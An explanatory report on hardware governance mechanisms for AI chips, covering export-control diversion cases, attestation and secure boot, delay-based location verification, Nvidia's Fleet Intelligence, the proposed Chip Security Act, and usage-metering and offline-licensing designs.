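# Trusting Governance Controls Built into AI Chips: Tampering, Misuse and Control of the Keys

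## AI chips, export controls and controls built into hardware

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of a chip, its enclosure or its firmware (the low-level software that operates the hardware) that report or limit how the chip is used. Governments and researchers have proposed them for AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models. Their main purpose would be to enforce United States export controls, which restrict sales of these processors to China and some other countries. The mechanisms would operate in machines that the government does not own, often on another continent. Their value therefore depends on whether the government can rely on them when the owner has physical access to the chip, and whether the owner can trust that nobody will misuse them.

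An AI accelerator, or AI chip, does the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the products. It handles thousands of these operations at once, compared with a few for an ordinary processor. Nvidia's H100, one of the restricted chips, has 80 billion transistors, and developers of the largest models link many thousands of such chips in a single data centre.

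Regulators focus on chips because the other ingredients of AI are harder to control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make control easier. Training needs buildings that draw a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect it. Sellers can withhold advanced chips from a buyer, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a trained model at almost no cost. And the number of operations can be measured and is a rough proxy for what a model can do. But as chips and algorithms improve, a given capability takes less hardware, so a government that wants to keep restricting the same capability has to restrict more and more chips.

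### Export controls and the chips they lose sight of

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export licensing for advanced AI chips, first restricted their export to China in October 2022 and has widened the restrictions several times since. Its reasons are mainly military. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, lists the uses it is meant to prevent, including developing better conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

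The same rule applies to transfers and changes of use after the first sale, even if the chips' current holder took no part in the original purchase, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. An overseas data centre that bought its chips lawfully may need a new licence before it rents computing power above a threshold equivalent to roughly 760 H100s to companies based in China. But officials have no dependable way to learn where the chips went or who is using them.

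Enforcement still relies largely on paperwork. An exporter checks the buyer's name against the Entity List, the bureau's list of blacklisted organisations. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how a smuggler can set up a shell company within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the list. In one reported case, a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia and installed them in a local data centre for inspectors to see, after which the chips went to China.

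Since officials cannot tell honest buyers from dishonest ones after the sale, they restrict whole countries. The November rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, though it exempts companies with US headquarters if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Supporters of hardware controls argue that a government that could check individual chips might not need to treat every buyer in Malaysia as a diversion risk.

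Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade through public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, in roughly six months. These figures are minimums, because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named.

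Criminal cases point to a far larger trade. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a press release of March 2026, describes a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers on the defendants' instructions. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, more than thirty times everything C4ADS could document. One of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026); the claims against the other two are allegations. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) summarises a separate indictment alleging false paperwork and shipments through third countries.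 *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the diversion "indisputable" but its exact volume unknown.

Prosecutors in the $2.5 billion case also say the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers, first for an audit by the manufacturer and later for an inspection by the Commerce Department. Smugglers can copy the casings and serial-number labels that an inspector might rely on. A chip that could prove its own identity would be much harder to replace with a dummy.

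### The proposed controls

Location verification checks that a chip is where its owner says it is, for example by timing the chip's replies to a server at a known place. Usage metering counts the computation a chip performs, so someone can report the total or enforce a limit. A kill switch lets someone other than the owner stop or cripple a chip by sending a command or withholding a licence the chip needs to run.

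Location verification is the closest to becoming law. The Chip Security Act would require it for advanced AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that the Act was under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill in November 2026, although the chip industry's trade association had objected that its mandates were "potentially infeasible". The other two are less developed. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those an arms-control-style treaty would need most, including metering and enforcement on the chip itself, were among the least mature.

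CNAS points out that companies already use the underlying technology: Apple's iPhones use hardware checks to block unauthorised applications, Google uses them to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and video-game companies use them against cheats. The iPhone and the games are the closer precedents, because the hardware restrains its owner. But a games company loses little when one cheat gets through, while a government trying to keep computing power from a foreign army faces an opponent with laboratories, money and as much time with the chip as it wants. CNAS concedes that makers do not usually design commercial mechanisms to withstand such an opponent.

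### What happens when a chip starts

All of these controls depend on a few cryptographic tools, which are easiest to understand by following one chip to a data centre.

The basic tool is a pair of keys, two very large numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. The owner uses the private key *sk* to compute a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) on a message *m*. Anyone with the public key *pk* can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which returns "valid" only if the matching private key made the signature and nobody has changed the message since. The scheme is secure as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one.

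The chip in this example leaves the factory with data from two such key pairs. The first pair belongs to the maker, which keeps the private key on a guarded company machine and writes the public key, or a short fingerprint of it, into permanent memory on every chip of that model. The second pair belongs to this chip alone. Its private key stays inside the chip, and the maker signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip with a particular serial number. The keys stored on the chip and a small start-up program that nobody can rewrite after manufacture form the root of trust, on which all the chip's other security checks depend.

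When the chip powers on, the permanent program runs first. It reads the firmware from storage and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the firmware changes. Then it uses the maker's public key to check the signature on that hash. If the signature is valid, the firmware runs; if not, the chip stops or falls back to a recovery mode. The firmware checks the next layer of software in the same way, and that layer checks the one after it. Engineers call this sequence secure boot, and software with the maker's signature is called signed firmware. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so many chips also keep a version counter that only increases and reject any version below it.

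Secure boot protects the chip from unapproved software, but it doesn't let anyone elsewhere check what the chip is running. Attestation makes that possible. As each layer loads, the chip records its hash. A remote party, such as an official or the maker's own server, sends a fresh random number. The chip returns that number with the recorded hashes and signs the whole message with its private key. The remote party checks the certificate to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip, then checks the signature, and then compares the hashes with a list of approved software. Without the random number, someone could record a genuine response and send it again months later.

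A replica server with a perfect label would fail this test because it has no private key to sign with. Attestation identifies the chip and the software, but it doesn't show where the chip is without some further measurement. A valid signature shows where firmware came from, but not whether it contains a mistake or does something the owner would object to. If someone copies the private key out of the chip, another machine can impersonate the chip.

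The two key pairs also protect different people. A government can believe a chip's location checks and usage reports only while the chip's private key stays secret. The maker or some other authority holds the other private key, and the chip accepts any firmware update or shutdown order with the right signature, so the owner is safe from forged orders only while that key stays secret. A thief who copied one chip's key could impersonate only that chip, but a thief with the maker's signing key could sign firmware that every chip of that model would accept.

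### Backdoors and declared access

A backdoor is a way in that someone has hidden from the owner, though critics often use the word for any governance control built into a chip. If the maker or the government tells buyers that a control exists and what it does, the control is declared access. The difference matters for consent because buyers can refuse a control they know about, factor it into the price they will pay, or plan around it.

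Official access to a device can be unsafe even when it is publicly disclosed, because anyone who steals the means of access can do whatever the official could do. CNAS contrasts Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module that protects the user's own data, with the Clipper chip, a National Security Agency encryption device that gave officials a way to read private communications. The government announced this access openly when it proposed the chip in 1993, but CNAS and many others call it a back door, and CNAS judges that the chip had severe privacy and security flaws.

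The access a chip's maker declares can also expand after the sale. A buyer might accept a chip whose firmware only answers location checks, but the maker can later sign an update that makes the chip report more, and the owner may be unable to read the new code well enough to notice. CNAS argues that good designs need neither secret monitoring nor insecure backdoors. Engineers may be able to build such chips, but a buyer in another country needs a way to confirm that the installed chip follows the published design.

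### Four parties and their fears

The chip maker has the most technical power. It designs the root of trust, signs the firmware and usually knows every chip's identity, and some firms already sell operating licences that let them switch off certain chip features remotely. A maker fears losing foreign customers who suspect its products, and it worries that a government will order it to use its power over the chips. It also fears the theft of a signing key, which could put every chip it has sold at risk. CNAS observes that broad export controls already give foreign companies a reason to remove American firms from their supply chains. Controls built into chips could strengthen that reason if buyers distrusted them, or weaken it if they let Washington relax the broad export controls.

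The controlling government, which is the United States in most current proposals, can make a control a condition of export and punish companies within its reach, but it cannot easily see inside a data centre abroad. Its main fear is being falsely reassured by valid signatures from chips that have been moved or are doing work they should not. The seriousness of this danger depends on who holds the chips. Ansari distinguishes between commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states, and argues that against the strongest of them regulators should aim for tamper evidence, because absolute resistance to tampering is too much to expect. Tamper evidence means that an attempt to alter a device leaves traces an inspector can find.

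Unlike the other parties, the chip's owner has physical possession and can disconnect the machine, move it, open it and study it for years. Most owners, such as cloud companies and universities, have no wish to do this, but a smuggler's customer has the same opportunities. Honest owners fear that their chips will be shut down during a trade dispute or through a clerical error, or that a reporting channel will leak commercial secrets. If the controlling government orders an unjustified shutdown, the hardware will carry it out as designed, so only the rules about who may use the keys and when can protect the owner.

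The outside intruder may be a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service. It has no lawful role in the system and starts with neither the chip nor the keys. But a control that can stop thousands of accelerators, or locate them all, is a valuable target. The intruder mostly fears discovery, because victims who learn of the theft can replace the keys and block the way it got in. These roles can overlap. A state whose laboratories hold smuggled chips is an owner, and its intelligence service may also be trying to break into the maker's network.

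A control can fail because the owner defeats it. The chip then reports a false location or count, or keeps running when it should have stopped, and the government acts on a false signed statement. Someone can also alter the chip or its firmware during design, manufacture or shipping. If the alteration lies beneath the start-up checks, the chip may pass them all, and either the owner or the government may be the victim. Finally, an intruder can take over a control that works as designed and stop the chip with a validly signed order, in which case the owner bears the loss.

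Protecting against one of these failures can make another worse. For example, sealing a chip so that its owner cannot tamper with the control also makes it harder for the owner to check whether someone else has already tampered with it.

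## Location verification by signal delay

A chip in Shenzhen can return the same attestation as a chip in Singapore, but a verifier can tell them apart by timing their replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies quickly must be nearby. Current proposals to time AI chips go back to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They found that timing is far less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake. They also found it precise enough to help enforce export controls.

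### Timing the reply

The measurement needs a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. The server sends the chip a fresh random number, as in attestation, and starts its clock. The chip signs the number and sends it back. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, then checks the signature. The owner can't change the result by resetting the chip's clock, because the measurement uses only the server's clock.

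The server can now work out the greatest distance at which the chip could be:

d ≤ v(T − t) / 2

Here *d* is the distance between the server and the chip, *T* is the time from sending the challenge to receiving the reply, *t* is the shortest time in which the chip could compute the signature, and *v* is the greatest speed at which the signal could travel. Subtracting *t* from *T* gives the signal's travel time. Multiplying that by *v* gives the round-trip distance, and dividing by two gives the distance one way.

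Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip can be at most about 100 km away for each millisecond of round-trip delay. Light in air or a vacuum covers about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to about 150 km. A verifier has to use the larger figure unless they know that the whole route runs through fibre.

Suppose a buyer has declared that a chip is in Singapore, and a landmark server elsewhere in the city times its reply at 3 milliseconds. If the chip needs at least 1 millisecond to sign, the signal spent no more than 2 milliseconds travelling there and back. The chip is therefore within 200 km of the server if the signal went by fibre, and within 300 km whatever the route. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, or about 17 at the speed of light. It could still be in Johor Bahru,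 the Malaysian city across the strait, because that distance adds only about a quarter of a millisecond.

The result is less clear when the nearest server is far away. For a chip that really is in Jakarta, about 900 km from Singapore, a signal's round trip by fibre takes at least 9 milliseconds, but cables take detours and data waits in queues, so it might take 20. A 20-millisecond delay puts the chip within 2,000 km of Singapore if the signal travels at fibre speed, which rules out Shenzhen, but the limit at the speed of light is 3,000 km, which includes it. A landmark server in Jakarta would remove this ambiguity, and for this reason IAPS treats server placement as one of the main practical problems.

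IAPS puts the precision of timing methods at about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other conditions. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. Twenty miles of fibre adds only about a third of a millisecond to a round trip, so the method can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres, though it can distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, which is closer to what export officials need to know.

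An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so delay can only make the chip look farther away than it is. A quick reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one proves very little because the chip may be distant or the network may be busy. Each reply sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server, so the verifier can send many challenges and keep the fastest reply, which gives the tightest limit. With several servers, each server's limit forms a circle around it on the map, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap, even if the owner enlarges them by adding delay.

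The owner of a chip in Shenzhen can hide its exact position by delaying its replies, but can't make them arrive quickly enough for the chip to appear to be in Singapore. This asymmetry suits export controls, because an honest owner only has to show that a chip is outside China, and a prompt reply to a nearby server does that. IAPS thinks chip makers should add the feature for this anti-smuggling task as soon as possible. It distinguishes this from the harder task of finding a chip with no idea where to look.

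The argument holds only if *v* and *t* are true physical limits. A verifier could get a sharper estimate by using typical internet speeds for *v*, but IAPS warns that private fibre lines are faster because they avoid much of the usual congestion. Overestimating *t* also makes the chip seem closer than the evidence justifies, by 100 to 150 km for each millisecond of error. Setting *t* to zero is always safe but gives a looser limit.

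### Keeping the key in the chip

The formula gives the maximum distance to whatever device computed the signature. If a smuggler moved the chip to Shenzhen and left an ordinary computer in Singapore to relay messages, the check would still work, because the trip to Shenzhen and back would add to the measured delay. But if someone had extracted the chip's private key, a computer in Singapore with a copy could sign the challenge itself. The server would then receive a valid signature without the extra delay, and the chip would appear to be in Singapore.

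Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia doesn't design its attestation system to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. They propose identifying each chip by its unique manufacturing irregularities instead of by a stored key. In their program, a chip's processing units race repeatedly to add one to a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter differs from chip to chip, so a record of that order serves as a fingerprint. A number called a seed sets the delays and other details of the race, so the same chip produces a different fingerprint for each seed.

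Before a sale, the maker or a regulator would run the program on the chip with many seeds and store the resulting fingerprints. Later, a landmark server would send the chip an unused seed, time the reply and compare its fingerprint with the stored one. Like the fresh random number in the ordinary exchange, an unused seed prevents the owner from reusing saved replies.

Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200 chips rented from a cloud provider. They ran it ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs, and used eight of every ten runs as the stored record and the other two as later checks. A single check identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from two checks, they identified every chip correctly, though with so few chips the true rate could be as low as 98.5%.

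Twenty-four chips is a tiny sample for a system that would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands. Tee and Happel say the method needs tests on many more chips, and nobody yet knows whether the fingerprints stay the same after shipping, restarts and temperature changes. They also haven't shown that an owner couldn't compute a chip's fingerprint without the chip. If an owner could, the fingerprint would have the same weakness as a key that can be copied. As a partial answer, they propose developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some secret, so that an owner who had defeated the known ones couldn't count on defeating the next.

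Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the server has to subtract as *t*. A round trip by fibre between Singapore and Shenzhen takes 26 milliseconds, less than 1% of that, so the server couldn't tell the two cities apart if the running time varied by 26 milliseconds. Tee and Happel require a consistent running time but don't report how much theirs varied. To prepare a new seed for every day of five years, at eight runs per seed, a maker would also have to run each chip for almost twelve hours before selling it.

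### Satellites, inventory software and inspectors

Satellite positioning, the obvious alternative, is usually precise to about 3 to 100 metres according to IAPS, much better than timing can achieve. But a GPS receiver relies on whatever radio signals reach it, and IAPS estimates that faking those signals can cost as little as $200. The genuine signals are also too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Methods using nearby phone masts and wifi routers can locate a device to within 50 to 500 metres in a city, but they depend on insecure public networks and would usually need an extra antenna. IAPS thinks these methods might suffice for a closely supervised company that is very worried about getting caught, but not for an owner with a strong reason to cheat.

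Inventory software lists the machines on an owner's network, often with their serial numbers and the site where the owner has registered them. It costs little, and many data centres already use it. It is less useful for export enforcement because the owner runs it and supplies much of the information, which makes it less reliable when the owner may be breaking the rules.

Unlike a timing server, an inspector can see which room a server is in and follow up on problems, for example by asking staff where a missing rack went. An inspector could also catch replica servers by requesting an attestation from each machine on the spot. The main obstacle is the labour involved. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends saving inspections for high-risk exports because the Bureau of Industry and Security has a small budget and outdated technology. Video inspections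 are cheaper, but an owner could stage one or use AI to generate the footage.

CSET compared all these methods for its September report, as Jacob Feldgoise, one of its three authors, explained to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). The researchers assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and concluded that only physical inspections and timing currently meet all four criteria. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two on cost. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. This result depends on the range of assumptions simulated, but not on a single guess about the price of a server or an inspector's visit.

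Timing works only on a chip that is switched on and connected. Avellar notes that it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when many smuggled chips disappear. A smuggler's customer can also keep a chip off the internet permanently. The regulator then learns that the chip has stopped responding, which is a reason to investigate but doesn't show where it went. Avellar therefore suggests using timing to flag suspicious chips, then sending an inspector or demanding a video inspection.

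A chip's failure to respond is informative only if someone knows that it should be responding. An AI chip may pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor, a reseller and then a data centre, and any of them may lose track of it or have a reason to lie. CSET therefore recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and for reporting any that are elsewhere. That body could be the bureau, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET would have a certified third party run the timing servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

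Estimates of the cost have risen as the proposals have become more detailed. IAPS thought a scheme using only software on the chip would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It expects location verification to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks the method's shortcomings limit its net value and have had too little attention. It recommends that the bureau first let companies choose their own methods, then decide after a testing period whether to make any of them compulsory.

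Even a perfect location check wouldn't show who is using the chip. A data centre in Malaysia could rent its chips over the internet to a company in China, and the check would correctly place every chip in Malaysia. The Commerce Department's November rule on remote access covers this kind of rental, but officials need customer records to enforce it, because a timing server measures only the distance to the hardware.

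### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a service that reports the location of its chips, although it began as a maintenance tool. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that customers would install themselves to help data-centre operators watch for overheating, power spikes and failing parts. The software would be read-only, so it could collect data but not change how a chip worked. Nvidia also stated that its chips had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

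Nvidia now offers the service for free under the name Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent collects each chip's power use, temperature, workload, errors, and driver and firmware versions, along with the condition of the connections between chips, and sends this data to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia is releasing the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects.

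The agent also requests an attestation from each chip, which a separate Nvidia service checks, and the customer sees a pass or a fail. These checks run daily or whenever the customer requests them. According to Nvidia, Fleet Intelligence can monitor three generations of data-centre chip (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin) but supports attestation only on the last two. For Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, the service has to rely on what software on the owner's own server reports, without a signature from the chip.

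Even a valid signature wouldn't establish where a chip is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), a paper on identifying rented chips, notes that Nvidia's attestation contains nothing about the machine's location. Nvidia's technical description mentions location only as a way for customers to group machines they have enrolled at the same site. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service also uses communication delay to judge whether chips are at authorised sites. If so, its reliability depends on where the timing servers are and whether the chip itself signs the reply. If the agent answers instead, the timing shows only how far away the agent is.

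The service is no longer optional for many customers. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that computing providers in Southeast Asia had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for all neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, and Nvidia would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the wider overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

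Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia announced no starting date, didn't list the chips covered and didn't say what would happen to a company that refused. Nvidia also didn't say whether the bureau would receive the data outside an audit. The software was described as optional in December 2025, but less than a year later Nvidia said that foreign cloud companies would have to use it. Nvidia could do this by changing its terms of business, without changing the chips.

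Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That estimate is very uncertain, because researchers have to infer the size of the trade from known cases, but it suggests that the service covers fewer chips than smugglers have already moved. Coverage is also uneven, because neoclouds that want to keep buying from Nvidia have a reason to install the agent, while holders of smuggled chips have a strong reason to avoid it.

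Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged this kind of limit before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to help detect and prevent smuggling, but added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government would have to cooperate. He also testified that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. Routine location records would give the company firmer evidence than its impression of a customer, at least while the chips stayed connected.

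### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia can change its own requirement at any time, and the requirement doesn't bind other chip makers. The Chip Security Act would make location verification a legal condition of export. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 is looser than the tracking mandate that news reports often describe.

If the Chip Security Act became law, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition from the committee's text, under which the mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" would count. It must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted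 the chip, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques feasible when the Act becomes law.

The options range from strict to very weak, so the Act's effect depends largely on which ones the department chooses after the bill passes. Newsroom America lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chips. An attestation here is a company's legal statement and involves no cryptography. If the department accepted attestations alone, the Act would add another document to the paperwork that smugglers already falsify. If it required timed signals, every covered chip would need to support them.

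Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, also identifies a weakness in the inspection option. If an owner knows the date of a periodic inspection, they can prepare for it. The replica servers in the $2.5 billion smuggling case lend this objection some support.

Supporters and opponents also disagree about whether the Act would lead to remote shutdowns. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by a group campaigning for it, claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. But the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the Act as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's capability, such as a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop the chip from working outside a set area. This would prevent the department from citing the Act to demand a kill switch, but it wouldn't stop a maker from adding one voluntarily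 or another law from requiring one.

Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate version of U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version a week later, and the U.S. Congress record lists co-sponsors from both parties. The original bill covered high-performance AI chips in two export-control categories and would have made exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Huizenga also proposed the bill as an amendment to a defence bill in 2025 (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*), but it didn't become law that year.

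The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its rewritten version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, a copy of Congress's log of actions on the bill. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office's official cost estimate, gives the same date. It estimates that the Bureau of Industry and Security would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That figure covers writing rules, processing licences and reporting to Congress, but not what companies would spend on the mechanisms themselves.

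After the committee vote, the bill still had to pass the full House, and supporters turned to the annual National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress almost always passes. In July 2026 the Senate's managers planned to include the Chip Security Act in a package of amendments to that chamber's defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news item on the senator's website. Democrats blocked the start of debate that same week for reasons unrelated to chips. By mid-October the full House had passed its own defence bill, but the Senate's version had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators were still discussing the chip provisions in November, when Rehman expected a final text the next month,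 and the Chip Security Act was still a proposal at the start of December.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body that called the mandates "potentially infeasible", also called them "new" and "untested" when it opposed the bill in March 2026. The Tech Policy Press opinion article *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* goes further and argues that real-time tracking can't work at scale, because chips sit inside devices inside servers, often in facilities that outsiders can't see into.

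Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, gave a different answer in private. In an MIT Technology Review interview summarised by Newsroom America, he recalled that company representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. An account from a supporter of the bill is weak evidence by itself, but Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes it more believable.

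IAPS concluded that the timing method probably needs no new hardware, so chip makers could add it through software. A landmark server can measure the distance to a chip without information about the building or server that houses it, which answers much of the objection about opaque facilities. A company that couldn't make timing work could offer inspections instead, if the Commerce Department accepted them.

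The objection that the method is "untested" is harder to answer. Engineers have measured network delays for decades, and Nvidia has collected data from more than 100,000 chips, but mostly from customers who volunteered. A fair test would give the chips to a skilled team with a reason to cheat and check whether the servers detected it when the team moved the chips. CSET's proposed testing period could include such a trial before the Commerce Department required any one method.

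## Usage meters, expiring licences and kill switches

A location check can alert an official that a chip may have gone to Shenzhen, but it doesn't stop the chip from working there. Several researchers have proposed building limits on use into the hardware as well. A meter would count the chip's work, a signed operating licence would allow a fixed amount of it, and the chip would slow down or stop once it reached that amount. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American think tank, described such a scheme in 2024 and called it "offline licensing". The chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can fetch the licence on another machine and copy it across.

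### The meter, the licence and the throttle

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe the licence as a short file that contains one chip's identity number, the amount of work that chip may do and a serial number for the licence itself. The licensing authority signs the file with its private key. The chip checks the signature with a public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, much as it checks its firmware when it starts. Because the file names a particular chip, the owner can't use it on another one. The chip also rejects any licence whose serial number isn't higher than the last one it accepted, so the owner can't load the same licence twice.

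If a licence allows *A* operations and the chip performs *r* operations a second, the allowance lasts *A*/*r* seconds. A licence for 10²¹ operations would last about 29 days on a chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 58 days if the chip sat idle half the time. The allowance therefore has no fixed expiry date unless the authority adds one.

The meter doesn't have to count operations. O'Gara and colleagues list several quantities it could track, many of which modern AI chips already record, and match each to the work it suggests:

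| What the chip counts | What a high count suggests |
|---|---|
| Floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with fractions) | Multiplying large tables of numbers precisely |
| Integer operations | Multiplying them quickly, with less precision |
| Data moved to and from memory | Loading a model's parameters and training data |
| Data exchanged directly with other AI chips | Training or running one model on many chips |
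| Data exchanged with the rest of the server | Saving copies of a model, or training on many chips |
| Energy used, or clock cycles | A busy chip |

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposed a version of offline licensing based on clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's circuits, because they are easy to count and a fairly good measure of the volume of training. Counting several quantities at once would make tampering easier to notice, since an owner who falsified one count would have to keep it consistent with the others.

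The last part is the throttle, which limits the chip when it has no valid licence. It could restrict a single function, such as memory transfers, or all of them. Ansari reports that in RAND's version, an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance, so a one-month job would take more than eight years. The chip should still be able to start, run basic checks and accept a new licence, so that a mistake wouldn't make it permanently unusable.

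RAND cites Intel On Demand as a commercial precedent. Under this scheme, Intel's customers bought licences to unlock certain functions of their processors. The scheme shows that a chip maker can build a licence check into a product and find buyers for it, but it is a weaker precedent for security. An Intel customer who got around the check would have saved a fee, while a military laboratory that got around the check RAND proposes would gain full use of a restricted chip. Intel's licences also governed only selected functions, so a fault in the check wouldn't necessarily have stopped a customer's other work.

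O'Gara and colleagues point out that a chip that needs regular renewals is also worth less to a thief or smuggler. But they think confidence in hardware controls might have to be extremely high before any government rolled back its export controls.

### Three designs

The simplest design adapts existing counters. Nvidia's H100 records its arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use and traffic with other chips. A chipmaker could add logic to compare those counts with a licensed maximum. But engineers built the counters to debug software, and the firmware gives access to them. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a hostile owner and would use it mainly for domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate.

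The licence check could also run in existing firmware. In 2024 Petrie estimated that chips could support offline licensing within a year if they already verified their firmware, blocked a return to older versions and had secure memory that kept its contents without power. Public documents suggested that the H100 had all three features. But the licensing scheme would depend entirely on one check, so an attacker could concentrate on it.

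Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, replaces that check with thousands of small circuits called "security blocks", spread across the chip. Each block does a simple job that the rest of the chip relies on, such as sending data left or right according to its address. Each block keeps its own allowance of operations, which is zero when the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the authority. The authority signs the number and returns it as a licence, which the block checks with a public key wired into its circuits. Every operation then takes one off the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip's calculations go wrong.

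Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Most of each block is a circuit for checking signatures, which in compact form needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors at four per gate. To run the chip without a licence, an owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

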